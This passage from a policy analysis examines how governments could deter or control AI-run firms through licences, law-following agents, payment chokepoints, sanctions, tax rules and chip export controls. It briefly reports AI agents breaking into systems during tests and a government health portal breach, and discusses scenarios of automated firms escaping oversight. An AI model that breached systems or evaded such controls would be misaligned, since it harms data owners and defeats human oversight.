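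Developers are easier to find and often richer than the firms that use their models, and one change to a model can make thousands of firms safer. But responsibility for an agent is usually divided among the companies that train the model, adapt it and use it, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. The European Union's AI Act divides its duties among these companies and relies on each to inform the next, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm an agent causes would avoid the argument over blame, but the developer would then also pay for frauds that users had planned. And where anyone can download a model, its developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor how people use it.

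A licence gives a firm something to lose even if it has no savings. If a licence will bring in future profits worth 25 million today, a firm with 5 million in the bank has 30 million at stake. A 33% chance of losing everything is then roughly enough to deter a violation worth 10 million. The threat of losing a licence doesn't deter a firm that plans to commit one large fraud and disappear, because it doesn't value the future profits. The threat also fails if customers will deal with unlicensed firms. And a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a licence from a firm that supplies a whole city, so the threat may be weakest for the firms that can do the most harm.

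Shutting a firm down stops the harm whether or not the firm can pay. LoPucki calls companies run by software impossible to punish. Arbel and colleagues answer that any system with goals needs money and computing power, so taking these away is a real penalty. They compare a copied model without resources to DNA in a test tube. Their argument holds for a business that needs warehouses and trucks, but a fraud that needs only a website and a rented computer is much easier to restart, and its operator could keep a copy of the system and a second company ready.

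### Agents that refuse to break the law

Under all of these remedies, a firm can still choose to break the law when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes instead that developers build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to act illegally, whatever the expected profit.

Older proposals for making AI obey the law required programmers to translate laws into code, which they could do for only a few simple rules. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read laws as they are written. They propose giving AI agents legal duties but not legal rights, so an agent could break a law but couldn't own property or sue. They would start with high-stakes uses, especially in government, and with central parts of constitutional and criminal law.

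A refusal takes effect before the harm, so there is no enforcement lag. It also works when the firm has no assets, and the authorities don't have to discover the violation. If refusals were reliable, they would be better protection than any of the penalties above.

The most practical objection is that agents will often be unable to tell what the law is. Whether a contract term is unfair, for example, may remain unclear until a court rules on it. An agent that refused every doubtful act would be useless to an honest business, while one that refused only obvious crimes would allow many of the violations that regulators care about. Even an accurate agent would be mistaken in most of its refusals if few of the acts that a firm requests are illegal, for the same reason that most alarms from fraud-detection software can be false. Owners would need some way to appeal to a person, who might get used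 to approving everything.

A crime can also consist of steps that each look innocent. One agent might collect addresses, another write letters and a third receive payments, without any of them knowing that the letters are fraudulent. Agents that refuse to break the law can still do harmful things that no rule forbids, such as independently learning to charge cartel prices.

A firm whose agents refuse to break the law for profit will earn less than a rival whose agents break it, at least until the rival is caught. This competition would push firms to choose less scrupulous agents unless the requirement applied to all of them, much as it pushes the boards in Critch's story to stop meeting their automated chief executives. Some critics may also object to agents that obey every law, since governments sometimes pass unjust ones. Limiting the duty to the most serious laws reduces this worry but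 leaves lesser violations to the courts.

Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will obey the law, as this year's break-ins by AI agents during tests showed. A firm that wants to break the law can look for a model that will help. Arbel and colleagues point to a publicly released OpenAI model from which users had removed most of the safeguards. A government could allow only certified agents to register and require businesses to check the certificate. But a digital signature proves only that the signer holds the right key. A firm could register a law-following agent and let a different one use its key, so inspectors would also need a way to verify which model is running.

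## Whether payments outside supervision defeat enforcement

Most penalties for companies work only if the state can reach the firm's money. In one version of Critch's story, automated companies switch from banks to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer follow them. Whether this would protect a real firm depends on which businesses handle its payments and whether a government can make those businesses refuse the firm.

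### Why banks are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a good or service that a firm cannot do without and that few suppliers control, so a state can act on the firm through those suppliers. Bank payments are a chokepoint because nearly every business needs them and only licensed institutions provide them. To keep their licences, banks must identify their customers, report suspicious transfers, and freeze accounts when a court or a sanctions list requires it.

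The reports can be slow. An American bank generally has 30 days to file one after it detects suspicious activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Authorities then have to pick out the important ones from several million a year. But a bank can freeze an account on the day it receives the order.

Banks also neglect these duties. TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored over six years, and that three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. But the bank still had account records, which investigators could use to reconstruct the payments.

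An AI agent cannot open an ordinary bank account in its own name. The agent that manages Andon Labs' shop controls an account because a registered company stands behind it. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, does not require such a company. Any program can create an address on it and receive tokens within seconds.

Some of these tokens are stablecoins, which are meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Owners can leave their tokens with an exchange, which works much like a bank, or keep them in a self-hosted wallet, an address whose keys only the owner holds. The table shows how a state's power changes with the means of payment.

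| How the firm pays | What a state can see | What a state can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Names, amounts and dates, from the bank's records | Any transfer, through the bank |
| Stablecoin at a supervised exchange | The customer's name and the exchange's records | Any transfer, through the exchange or the token's issuer |
| Stablecoin in a self-hosted wallet | Amounts and addresses, but no names | Transfers, if the issuer is able and willing to freeze them |
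| Bitcoin or ether in a self-hosted wallet | Amounts and addresses, but no names | Conversion into ordinary money at a supervised business |
| Tokens sent through a mixing service | Deposits and withdrawals, but usually not which belong together | The people who run the service, and supervised businesses that accept the tokens |
| Credit or barter between firms | Company accounts, deliveries and electricity use | The supply of goods |

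### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

The program behind a typical stablecoin checks each transfer against a list of blocked addresses. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the tokens there can no longer move, even in a self-hosted wallet in another country. Governments cannot freeze banknotes this way. Two coins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up about 83% of all stablecoins by value, according to figures from ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site.

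The largest test of this power came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on the tracing company TRM Labs, reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether claims it acted within 30 minutes and froze more than $1.5 billion in total, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026).

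The freezes didn't prevent the theft, but they kept the thieves from using much of the money. Two weeks after the theft, companies and the American government had frozen more than $2.7 billion, or about 43% of the stolen money, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). The Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of this.

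An earlier theft went much worse for the victim. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.46 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and by the middle of that year only 3.8% of it had been recovered, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*. But freezing money does not return it to the victim, and the two thefts also differed in what the hackers took. The Bybit hackers took mostly ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. The Binance hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin two days after the theft.

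A freeze must be very fast to stop a thief who is converting stablecoins into other assets. Suppose the thief converts half of what remains every 20 minutes. A freeze after 40 minutes catches a quarter of the money, and one after two hours catches less than 2%. Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* describes an earlier partnership that carried out some freezes within 24 hours of a request. Bloomberg reported that the partnership closed in August 2026 amid slow responses and poor coordination. Its replacement has not published a target time.

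A private company often decides whether to freeze funds. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that the exchange had to ask two other companies for help during the Binance theft. Mistaken freezes can be hard to reverse. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (EMM Legal) calculates that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blocked. This could mean that Tether rarely freezes the wrong address, or that owners have little chance of a successful appeal. An honest AI-run firm that kept all its money in USDT could go out of business while it waited for a decision on its appeal.

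The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers licensed in the United States to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens only if that issuer can and will obey such orders. Licensed issuers must also back each token with safe assets, identify their customers and report suspicious activity. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027, and exchanges have until July 2028 to drop stablecoins whose issuers do not qualify.

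Freezes also give criminals a reason to look for other tokens. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes an example in its July update. After an issuer froze more than $29 million belonging to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF (2026) warns that businesses can't rely on the issuer as a safeguard when they accept such a token. However, a firm can pay suppliers with a token only if they accept it, and they have less reason to accept it if exchanges and banks refuse it.

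### Wallets that no institution holds

If two people each use a self-hosted wallet, they can pay each other without involving any business that has to identify them. In FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated such payments called them high risk, but only 23% of jurisdictions collected data on how large the payments were. FATF had tried to estimate the total itself but gave up because different companies' figures disagreed too much.

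The main control is therefore at the exchanges where people buy and sell tokens. A standard called the Travel Rule requires exchanges to collect the sender's and recipient's names and pass them on with a transfer. FATF (2026) reports that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had put the rule into law by July, up from 73% a year earlier. Almost half of those with such a law had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it.

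Large exchanges can also have criminal customers. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme still had an active account at the exchange HTX in August 2025. A Binance address that the US Treasury linked to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel had received more than $700,000, nearly all from accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange. These exchanges could have refused the business but did not, so passing a law is not enough.

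On the other hand, a public ledger makes some investigations much easier than cash does, because it records each transfer. In 2016 a hacker stole almost 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. American investigators followed the coins across the ledger, and in February 2022 they seized about 94,000 of them, by then worth $3.6 billion.

Tracing should work better against an operating business than against a thief, because a business has to keep dealing with the public. An inspector who buys something from an AI-run firm learns one of its payment addresses and can follow its transactions to look for suppliers. Chainalysis, a tracing company, has used the ledger to find scams that pay AI vendors. These scams received an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Larger operations may be more likely to buy AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the scams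 more profitable.

Tracing still gives the authorities an address instead of a name. If the money never reaches a business that has identified its customer, they may watch it for years without being able to seize it. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI was urging exchanges and other operators to block a published list of addresses after the theft. Tether could block USDT by itself, but the FBI had to ask many companies to block ether and bitcoin.

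### How AI agents pay

Payment companies and AI developers have introduced several standards that let agents buy things. The most important difference between them for a regulator is whether a bank takes part.

| Standard | Introduced | How the agent pays | Who can block the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | April 2025 | Card, using a digital credential tied to a registered agent | The cardholder's bank, Mastercard, or the seller and its payment processor |
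| x402 (Coinbase) | May 2025 | Usually a stablecoin | The token's issuer, the seller, or a settlement service if the seller uses one |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | September 2025 | Card, bank transfer or stablecoin | The businesses that handle the chosen means of payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | September 2025 | Usually a card, using a credential limited to one seller and a maximum amount | The cardholder's bank, the card network, or the seller and its payment processor |

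Google's standard adds a record of permission. The user digitally signs what the agent may buy, and the seller can check the signature. This could help an investigator establish whether an owner approved a purchase, but only if the owner wrote the instructions precisely enough.

With x402, the agent needs neither a card nor an account with the seller. It requests something from a website, such as a dataset, and the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. The seller, or a settlement service working for it, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the seller then delivers the data. If the token is USDC, Circle can freeze the agent's address at any time. But if the seller accepted a token without a freeze function and settled payments itself, only the seller could refuse the payment.

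Use of x402 is growing from a very low base. Around the start of 2026, its website reported about 75 million payments in 30 days, worth about $24 million, an average of 32 cents each. These figures include tests and speculation, and a burst of activity in October 2025 came largely from people buying a new speculative token. ForkLog puts all stablecoin transfers in January 2026 at $10.5 trillion, over 400,000 times as much. Most of that is probably trading rather than purchases of goods, but agents' payments are still a tiny part of the system.

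Under these standards, governments have so far been able to act through several businesses. An AI-run firm could escape their reach only by finding sellers that also wanted to avoid cards and freezable tokens, and most sellers want money they can spend anywhere.

### Sanctions on an exchange, a token and a program

Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022 for serving criminals. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers, and prosecutors said it had processed at least $96 billion since 2019. Tether froze about $23 million in USDT linked to the exchange, and Garantex suspended its services.

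A successor called Grinex soon took over. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, about five months after the seizure, saying that Garantex employees had created it and moved customers' funds there. The authorities had closed the exchange without removing its staff, its customers or their reasons for using it.

Garantex's customers recovered some of their money through A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues the token and backs it with deposits at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions. Russian businesses use it for trade that ordinary banks will not handle. Chainalysis put the token's first-year volume at more than $93 billion. The issuer has little reason to obey an American order, so the freeze function that worked against the Binance thieves does not help here.

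Sanctions still seem to have limited A7A5. The United States and Britain sanctioned businesses behind the token in August 2025, and the European Union banned transactions in it that autumn. In January 2026 the tracing company Elliptic reported that daily volume had fallen from a peak of about $1.5 billion to about $500 million. Because foreign suppliers prefer dollars, holders also often exchange the token for USDT, which Tether can freeze. A7A5 is therefore strong evidence that a state can sponsor a payment system outside its rivals' control, but weaker evidence that a firm could rely entirely on one.

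Tornado Cash posed a different problem because no company had to run it. It is a mixer, a program that pools tokens from many users so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Several users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody could change or control. The law allows the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and the court held that those parts were not property because nobody could own them.

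Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash fell immediately after the Treasury sanctioned it and later partly recovered. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but the authorities could still prosecute people. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the mixer's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It did not reach a verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

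Bayern's ownerless companies could cause a similar problem if the law treated their software as nobody's property. Enforcers could reach a company more easily in other ways, because it needs assets and suppliers, while Tornado Cash needs only a running blockchain. Legislators could also extend sanctions law to programs, though blocking software would affect its lawful users too.

Few governments have reached even this stage with decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain). FATF found that 93% of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service in their territory that fell under its standards. Only two had licensed or registered one.

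### How much illicit money moves this way

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate of $154 billion in illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, of which stablecoins made up 84%. TRM Labs's estimate was similar, at $158 billion. Both companies identify addresses they believe belong to criminals or people under sanctions, then add up what those addresses receive.

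This method misses every criminal whose address the company has not identified, so estimates for a given year tend to rise later. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at about $41 billion. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports a 161% increase from 2024 to 2025, which implies the 2024 figure had since grown to about $59 billion. The 2025 figure will probably grow too.

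The total also does not measure what criminals earned. Most of the increase came from sanctioned entities, and much of their business would be ordinary trade without the sanctions. The total may count the same token more than once as it moves between illicit addresses, and it may leave out drug money that changed hands as cash before anyone bought tokens with it.

Freezes reach only a small part of this money. EMM Legal reports that Tether froze $2.24 billion over 12 months. That is about 1.7% of the roughly $129 billion in illicit stablecoin transactions that Chainalysis counted for 2025, although the periods differ and Tether is not the only issuer. This is close to Europol's estimate of under 2% for illicit funds of all kinds. The Binance case shows that issuers can do much better when they know immediately which addresses to block, but usually nobody tells them early enough.

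Under Becker's condition, if a violation earned a firm 10 million dollars and the only penalty was a 1.7% chance of losing its money, the firm would need to have more than 588 million dollars at stake to be deterred. Freezing a known rogue firm's money can stop it from paying its suppliers, but at present the threat of freezing is a poor deterrent for firms that expect to remain unknown.

### Trade that needs little money

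Firms could avoid most payments by giving one another credit. Suppose firm A owes firm B $100, B owes firm C $100, and C owes A $90. After they cancel the debts that offset one another, a single $10 payment from A to C settles all $290. Large banks do this lawfully every day. CLS, which settles currency trades, says this reduces the money its members have to transfer by about 96%.

The state can still learn about such trade because firms have to keep accounts and pay tax on it. In the United States, organised barter exchanges must report their members' transactions to the tax authority. But if firms hide the trade or record it falsely, there is no bank to alert the authorities and no payment to freeze. Inspectors would have to compare the accounts with what the firms physically receive and use.

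Barter is usually inconvenient because each side has to want what the other offers. With 100 goods, it might also require exchange rates for 4,950 pairs of goods, while an economy with money needs only 100 prices. AI systems could calculate these rates and find chains of firms whose needs match, which would remove one reason barter has remained rare.

Payments outside supervision can become common even without AI, as they did in Russia in the 1990s. Many companies had too little cash to pay their bills, and by 1998 barter made up about half of industrial firms' sales, according to surveys of managers. Gas and electricity companies accepted goods and promissory notes, and some governments accepted taxes in kind. This made companies' true finances hard to assess and taxes hard to collect. But companies did not escape the state by bartering, since much of the trade revolved around energy suppliers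 in which the state held large stakes. Barter declined quickly after 1998 as cash became easier to obtain.

A voluntary Swiss network, the WIR system, has stayed much smaller. Its member businesses have traded with one another in their own currency since 1934, but they usually accept it for only part of a price because they need Swiss francs for wages, taxes and outside suppliers. An AI-run firm with no employees would need less official currency than these businesses. Pay accounts for about half of national income in the United States, and workers need official currency for food and rent, so automation removes one of the strongest links between companies and that currency.

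### How much a firm would have to buy inside

The strongest reply to Critch's story is that even a fully automated firm needs electricity, chips and land. If it has to buy these from suppliers that obey the law, a government can act on the suppliers without finding the firm's money. The reply gets weaker as more suppliers join the firm's own network and accept its tokens, credit or goods.

A simple calculation shows how far this would have to go. Suppose a firm makes a profit of *π* for every dollar it spends on inputs, and buys a share *s* of its inputs inside a closed network. The government then forbids everyone else to deal with it. Some outsiders still sell to the firm, but charge a fraction *m* extra for the risk. Its costs rise by (1 − *s*) × *m* per dollar, so it remains profitable if

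*s* > 1 − *π*/*m*.

The table shows the share of inputs at which the firm would break even.

| Extra charge by outsiders | Share bought inside, if profit is 10 cents per dollar spent | Share bought inside, if profit is 50 cents per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 200% | 95% | 75% |
| Outsiders refuse at any price | 100% | 100% |

A ban on dealing with a firm is weak if many suppliers are willing to break it for money, because a very profitable firm could pay a moderate extra charge and survive without any closed network. North Korea has found such suppliers. FATF cites investigators who found that North Korean entities had used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper, without first converting it into ordinary money. It also says that data on such purchases remain limited.

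The last row matters most for inputs that a firm can't replace. A data centre stops if outsiders refuse to sell it electricity, even if electricity is only 5% of the firm's spending and the other 95% goes to suppliers inside the network. A firm that is cut off can keep using the chips it already owns for years, but its stored electricity will last only a short time unless it can also generate its own. Land can't leave the country, so a government with a court order can send officials to it however the firm paid for it.

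If the network's firms together buy 10% of their inputs from outsiders, they also have to sell enough to outsiders to pay for them, or run down their savings. A government could act on those sales, since most customers would be paying from bank accounts. But voters might not want to lose the cheap goods, as in the Production Web.

A network could become independent suddenly. Suppose a firm needs 20 essential inputs, and each has the same chance of being available inside the network, independently of the others. If each input has a 90% chance of being available, the firm has only about a 12% chance of getting all 20 inside. If each has a 99% chance, the firm's chance rises to about 82%. A government that looked only at total spending would see the share bought inside the network rise by a few percentage points while it lost most of its power over the firm.

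No AI-run firm is known to be close to this point. The existing ones sell to the public and use ordinary suppliers. But Russia's energy companies came to accept goods instead of money within a few years, when it suited them and their customers. Governments could watch for a similar change by requiring large suppliers of power and computing to report how much of their output they sell for credit, goods or tokens that nobody can freeze.

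## Whether firms can escape to other jurisdictions

A government can order a power company to disconnect a firm only if the power company is on its territory, and its courts and police have much the same limit. An AI-run firm with few employees can keep its registration, servers and money in different countries, so the state whose people it harms may control little of what the firm needs.

### Splitting a firm across borders

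Imagine an AI-run firm that sells unsafe heaters to households in Germany. The table shows where it might keep each part of the business.

| Part of the firm | Location | What the state there can do | How fast the firm could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A Caribbean haven | Dissolve the company or disclose its owner | Days |
| Owner | Dubai | Question, arrest or extradite the owner | Days, if another country admits the owner |
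| AI software | Rented servers in Malaysia | Seize the servers or have them switched off | Hours, if a copy is ready elsewhere |
| Money | A bank in Singapore | Freeze the account | Minutes to days |
| Stock | A warehouse in Poland | Seize the goods | Weeks |
| Customers | Germany | Block the website and card payments, and stop deliveries | Never, without giving up the sales |

Germany can act alone only on the last row. Poland would probably help quickly, because both are in the European Union, but the other requests could take a long time. In 2013 a review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. An activity that doubled every 30 days would grow about a thousandfold in that time, if it found enough customers.

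AI agents have already caused harm across borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an agent from OpenAI, an American company, breached a government health data portal. Australia knows where to find OpenAI, which might not be true of a rogue firm.

### One permissive state

The argument for havens starts from the number of governments. The world has about 195 countries. If each had a 99% chance of refusing to host rogue firms, and they all decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept them would be

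1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 86%.

Hosting AI-run firms could also pay well. Anguilla, a British territory of about 16,000 people, earned roughly $32 million in 2023 from web addresses ending in ".ai", more than a fifth of its government's revenue. It would earn as much from 320 firms each paying $100,000 a year. A government that size would find the money hard to refuse, especially if the firms did their harm in other countries.

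Critch's stories include a version of this argument, in which countries with loose rules prosper and stricter ones have to follow. But a haven that only registers firms cannot supply them with customers, chips or a currency that people accept, so other states may still be able to stop its firms from doing business.

### What happened to tax havens

The best-measured test of whether firms can escape to other jurisdictions is how much profit they shift to tax havens. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) estimates that multinational companies shifted $1,038 billion to havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profit they booked outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975.

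The estimate compares profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies reported about 8 dollars of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. If the foreign companies would otherwise have resembled the local ones, about 94% of their Irish profit came from elsewhere. This method would work badly for AI-run firms, since a company without employees has no wages to compare with its profit.

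AI-run firms would also find it easy to shift profits. One common method is to move a patent, a trademark or an algorithm to a subsidiary in a tax haven. The subsidiary then charges the rest of the group for using it. Tax authorities have to judge whether the charge is what an unrelated company would have paid, but there may be no comparable sale for a unique AI system.

In 2021, 137 countries agreed on a way to make tax havens less attractive without the havens' consent. Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries’ Tax* (2026) describes it as a 15% minimum tax on multinationals with at least €750 million in yearly revenue. If a haven taxes a company's profit at 5%, the company's home country can collect the other 10%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays 15% either way, and a haven that keeps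 its rate low gives up revenue to other governments.

The United States obtained an exemption by threatening a retaliatory tax. The G7 group of rich countries gave way in mid-2025 to have the threat withdrawn (Accounting Times, 2026), and the wider group of 147 countries and territories agreed to the change in January 2026. Neither of the two top-up rules now applies to corporate groups with an American parent company (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals*, 2026), though these groups still owe American minimum taxes. No other country met the conditions for this exemption when the deal was announced, according to RSM (2026).

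The deal also lets governments give larger tax breaks for real business activity. Dom (2026), in *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives*, notes that a country can base the limit on a company's payroll or its physical assets. An AI-run firm with no staff but a large data centre could therefore qualify, and countries could compete to host it.

The minimum tax has nevertheless survived. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, prefer the deal to abandoning the tax. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the negotiations, expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6–44.6%, even with the American exemption. A reduction of that size would have left between $575 billion and $803 billion of the 2023 total in havens. Data from the tax's first year show higher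 tax rates for the companies it covers and no significant loss of investment or jobs.

A single large country can also achieve a lot by changing the rules for its own companies. In 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added measures against profit shifting. Gidron and colleagues find that the share of foreign profit American multinationals booked in tax havens fell from more than 50% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, while the share for companies from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. American companies accounted for the whole global decline in this share, though the timing does not prove that the law caused their decline.

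No AI-run firm is known to be near the €750 million threshold for the global minimum tax. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models how countries would respond to such a threshold. In its model, a minimum rate close to 15% leads havens to tax large multinationals more and keep a lower rate for small ones. Havens could do the same with safety rules, applying an international agreement to the largest AI-run firms and competing to attract the rest with weaker rules.

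### Ships that change flags

A ship on the high seas is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and owners can choose from many flags. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, though most of the owners live elsewhere.

Other governments have dealt with lax registries by regulating ships in port. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew, with deadlines running to 2015. International rules followed in 1992. European governments have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982, and inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it.

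Port rules have much less effect on ships that avoid the ports enforcing them. Russia moves much of its oil in old tankers that have obscure owners and mostly avoid Western ports. By December 2025 the European Union had sanctioned almost 600 of these ships. When a registry expels such a ship, the owner can find another flag or invent a registration. Gambia removed 72 tankers from its registry in November 2025 because their certificates were fraudulent.

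Sanctions worked better when they deterred the ports and buyers that the tankers still needed. The Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks the fleet, found that American listings took tankers out of service more often than European and British ones. In January 2025, for example, the company that runs the main oil ports in China's Shandong province told them to turn away ships on the American list.

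A powerful state can also ignore a ship's flag. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard began chasing a sanctioned tanker, the Bella 1, near Venezuela. During the chase, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia added the ship to its registry as the Marinera. American forces seized it in the North Atlantic on 7 January 2026. Russia protested but did not stop them. A haven much smaller than Russia would be even less able to protect a firm from the United States, though seizing one tanker is far easier than finding every copy of a firm's software.

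### Threatening the bank

Governments that can't reach a firm can threaten the foreign businesses that serve it, which is called a secondary sanction. Suppose a bank earns *b* from a sanctioned customer and *B* from business that depends on access to dollars. If keeping the customer would cost the bank that access with probability *q*, the bank should drop the customer when

*q* × *B* > *b*.

If a bank earns $5 million from the customer and $2 billion from its dollar business, a more than 0.25% chance of losing the dollar business is enough to make dropping the customer the better choice. The threat can therefore work even if the United States catches very few of the banks that defy it.

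American sanctions on Iran showed how strong this pressure can be. When the United States restored them in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to comply. Large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in America. Several European governments set up a separate payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023.

Pressure on Chinese banks had a less lasting effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. Many Chinese banks began to reject Russian payments, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. Traders then turned to small regional banks and intermediaries, and exports for all of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023.

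The threat fails when *B* is close to zero. The United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iran, but the bank had little American business to lose and kept handling Iranian payments for years. A state that wanted to host rogue firms could set up a similar bank for them, though the firms would then have to find suppliers willing to take money from it.

### When large markets get their way

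A company can be subject to American law even if it claims to have no headquarters. Binance made that claim for years, but in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder flew to Seattle to plead guilty too, although he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Binance had earned a great deal from American customers, and its business depended on companies that the United States could punish.

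European regulators had far less success with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search tool for police. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it about €100 million in total. Clearview has no European office and says that European law does not apply to it, and by late 2025 it had reportedly paid nothing. It did not need European customers to collect Europeans' photographs, so regulators had no sales to block.

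A government with a large market has the most power over firms that want to keep selling there, or whose banks or suppliers want to. It has much less power over a firm that harms people without trading with them, for example by breaking into their computers. It has some power over a fraudulent firm, which needs payments from its victims, but only until the firm has enough money to disappear.

Several countries acting together can also put economic pressure on others to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. Every country eventually joined. The trade rules were easier to enforce because relatively few companies made these chemicals, and even fewer make advanced AI chips.

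### Who controls the chips

An AI-run firm can change its registration in days, but its software has to run on physical computers. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only a small part of the total. Oxford researchers found the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations use.

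Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need. A haven making its own chips would need equipment from countries that might be trying to shut it down.

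The United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip restrictions and not money. But Chinese developers have still produced strong models, and the United States has loosened some restrictions for commercial reasons. It allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

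Smugglers have supplied more chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of a made-up company.

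Until recently, a Chinese company could also get round the controls by renting chips in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China or another restricted country computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

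The rule uses the chip supply to make foreign data centres check their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers some chips that data centres have already installed. Operators that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

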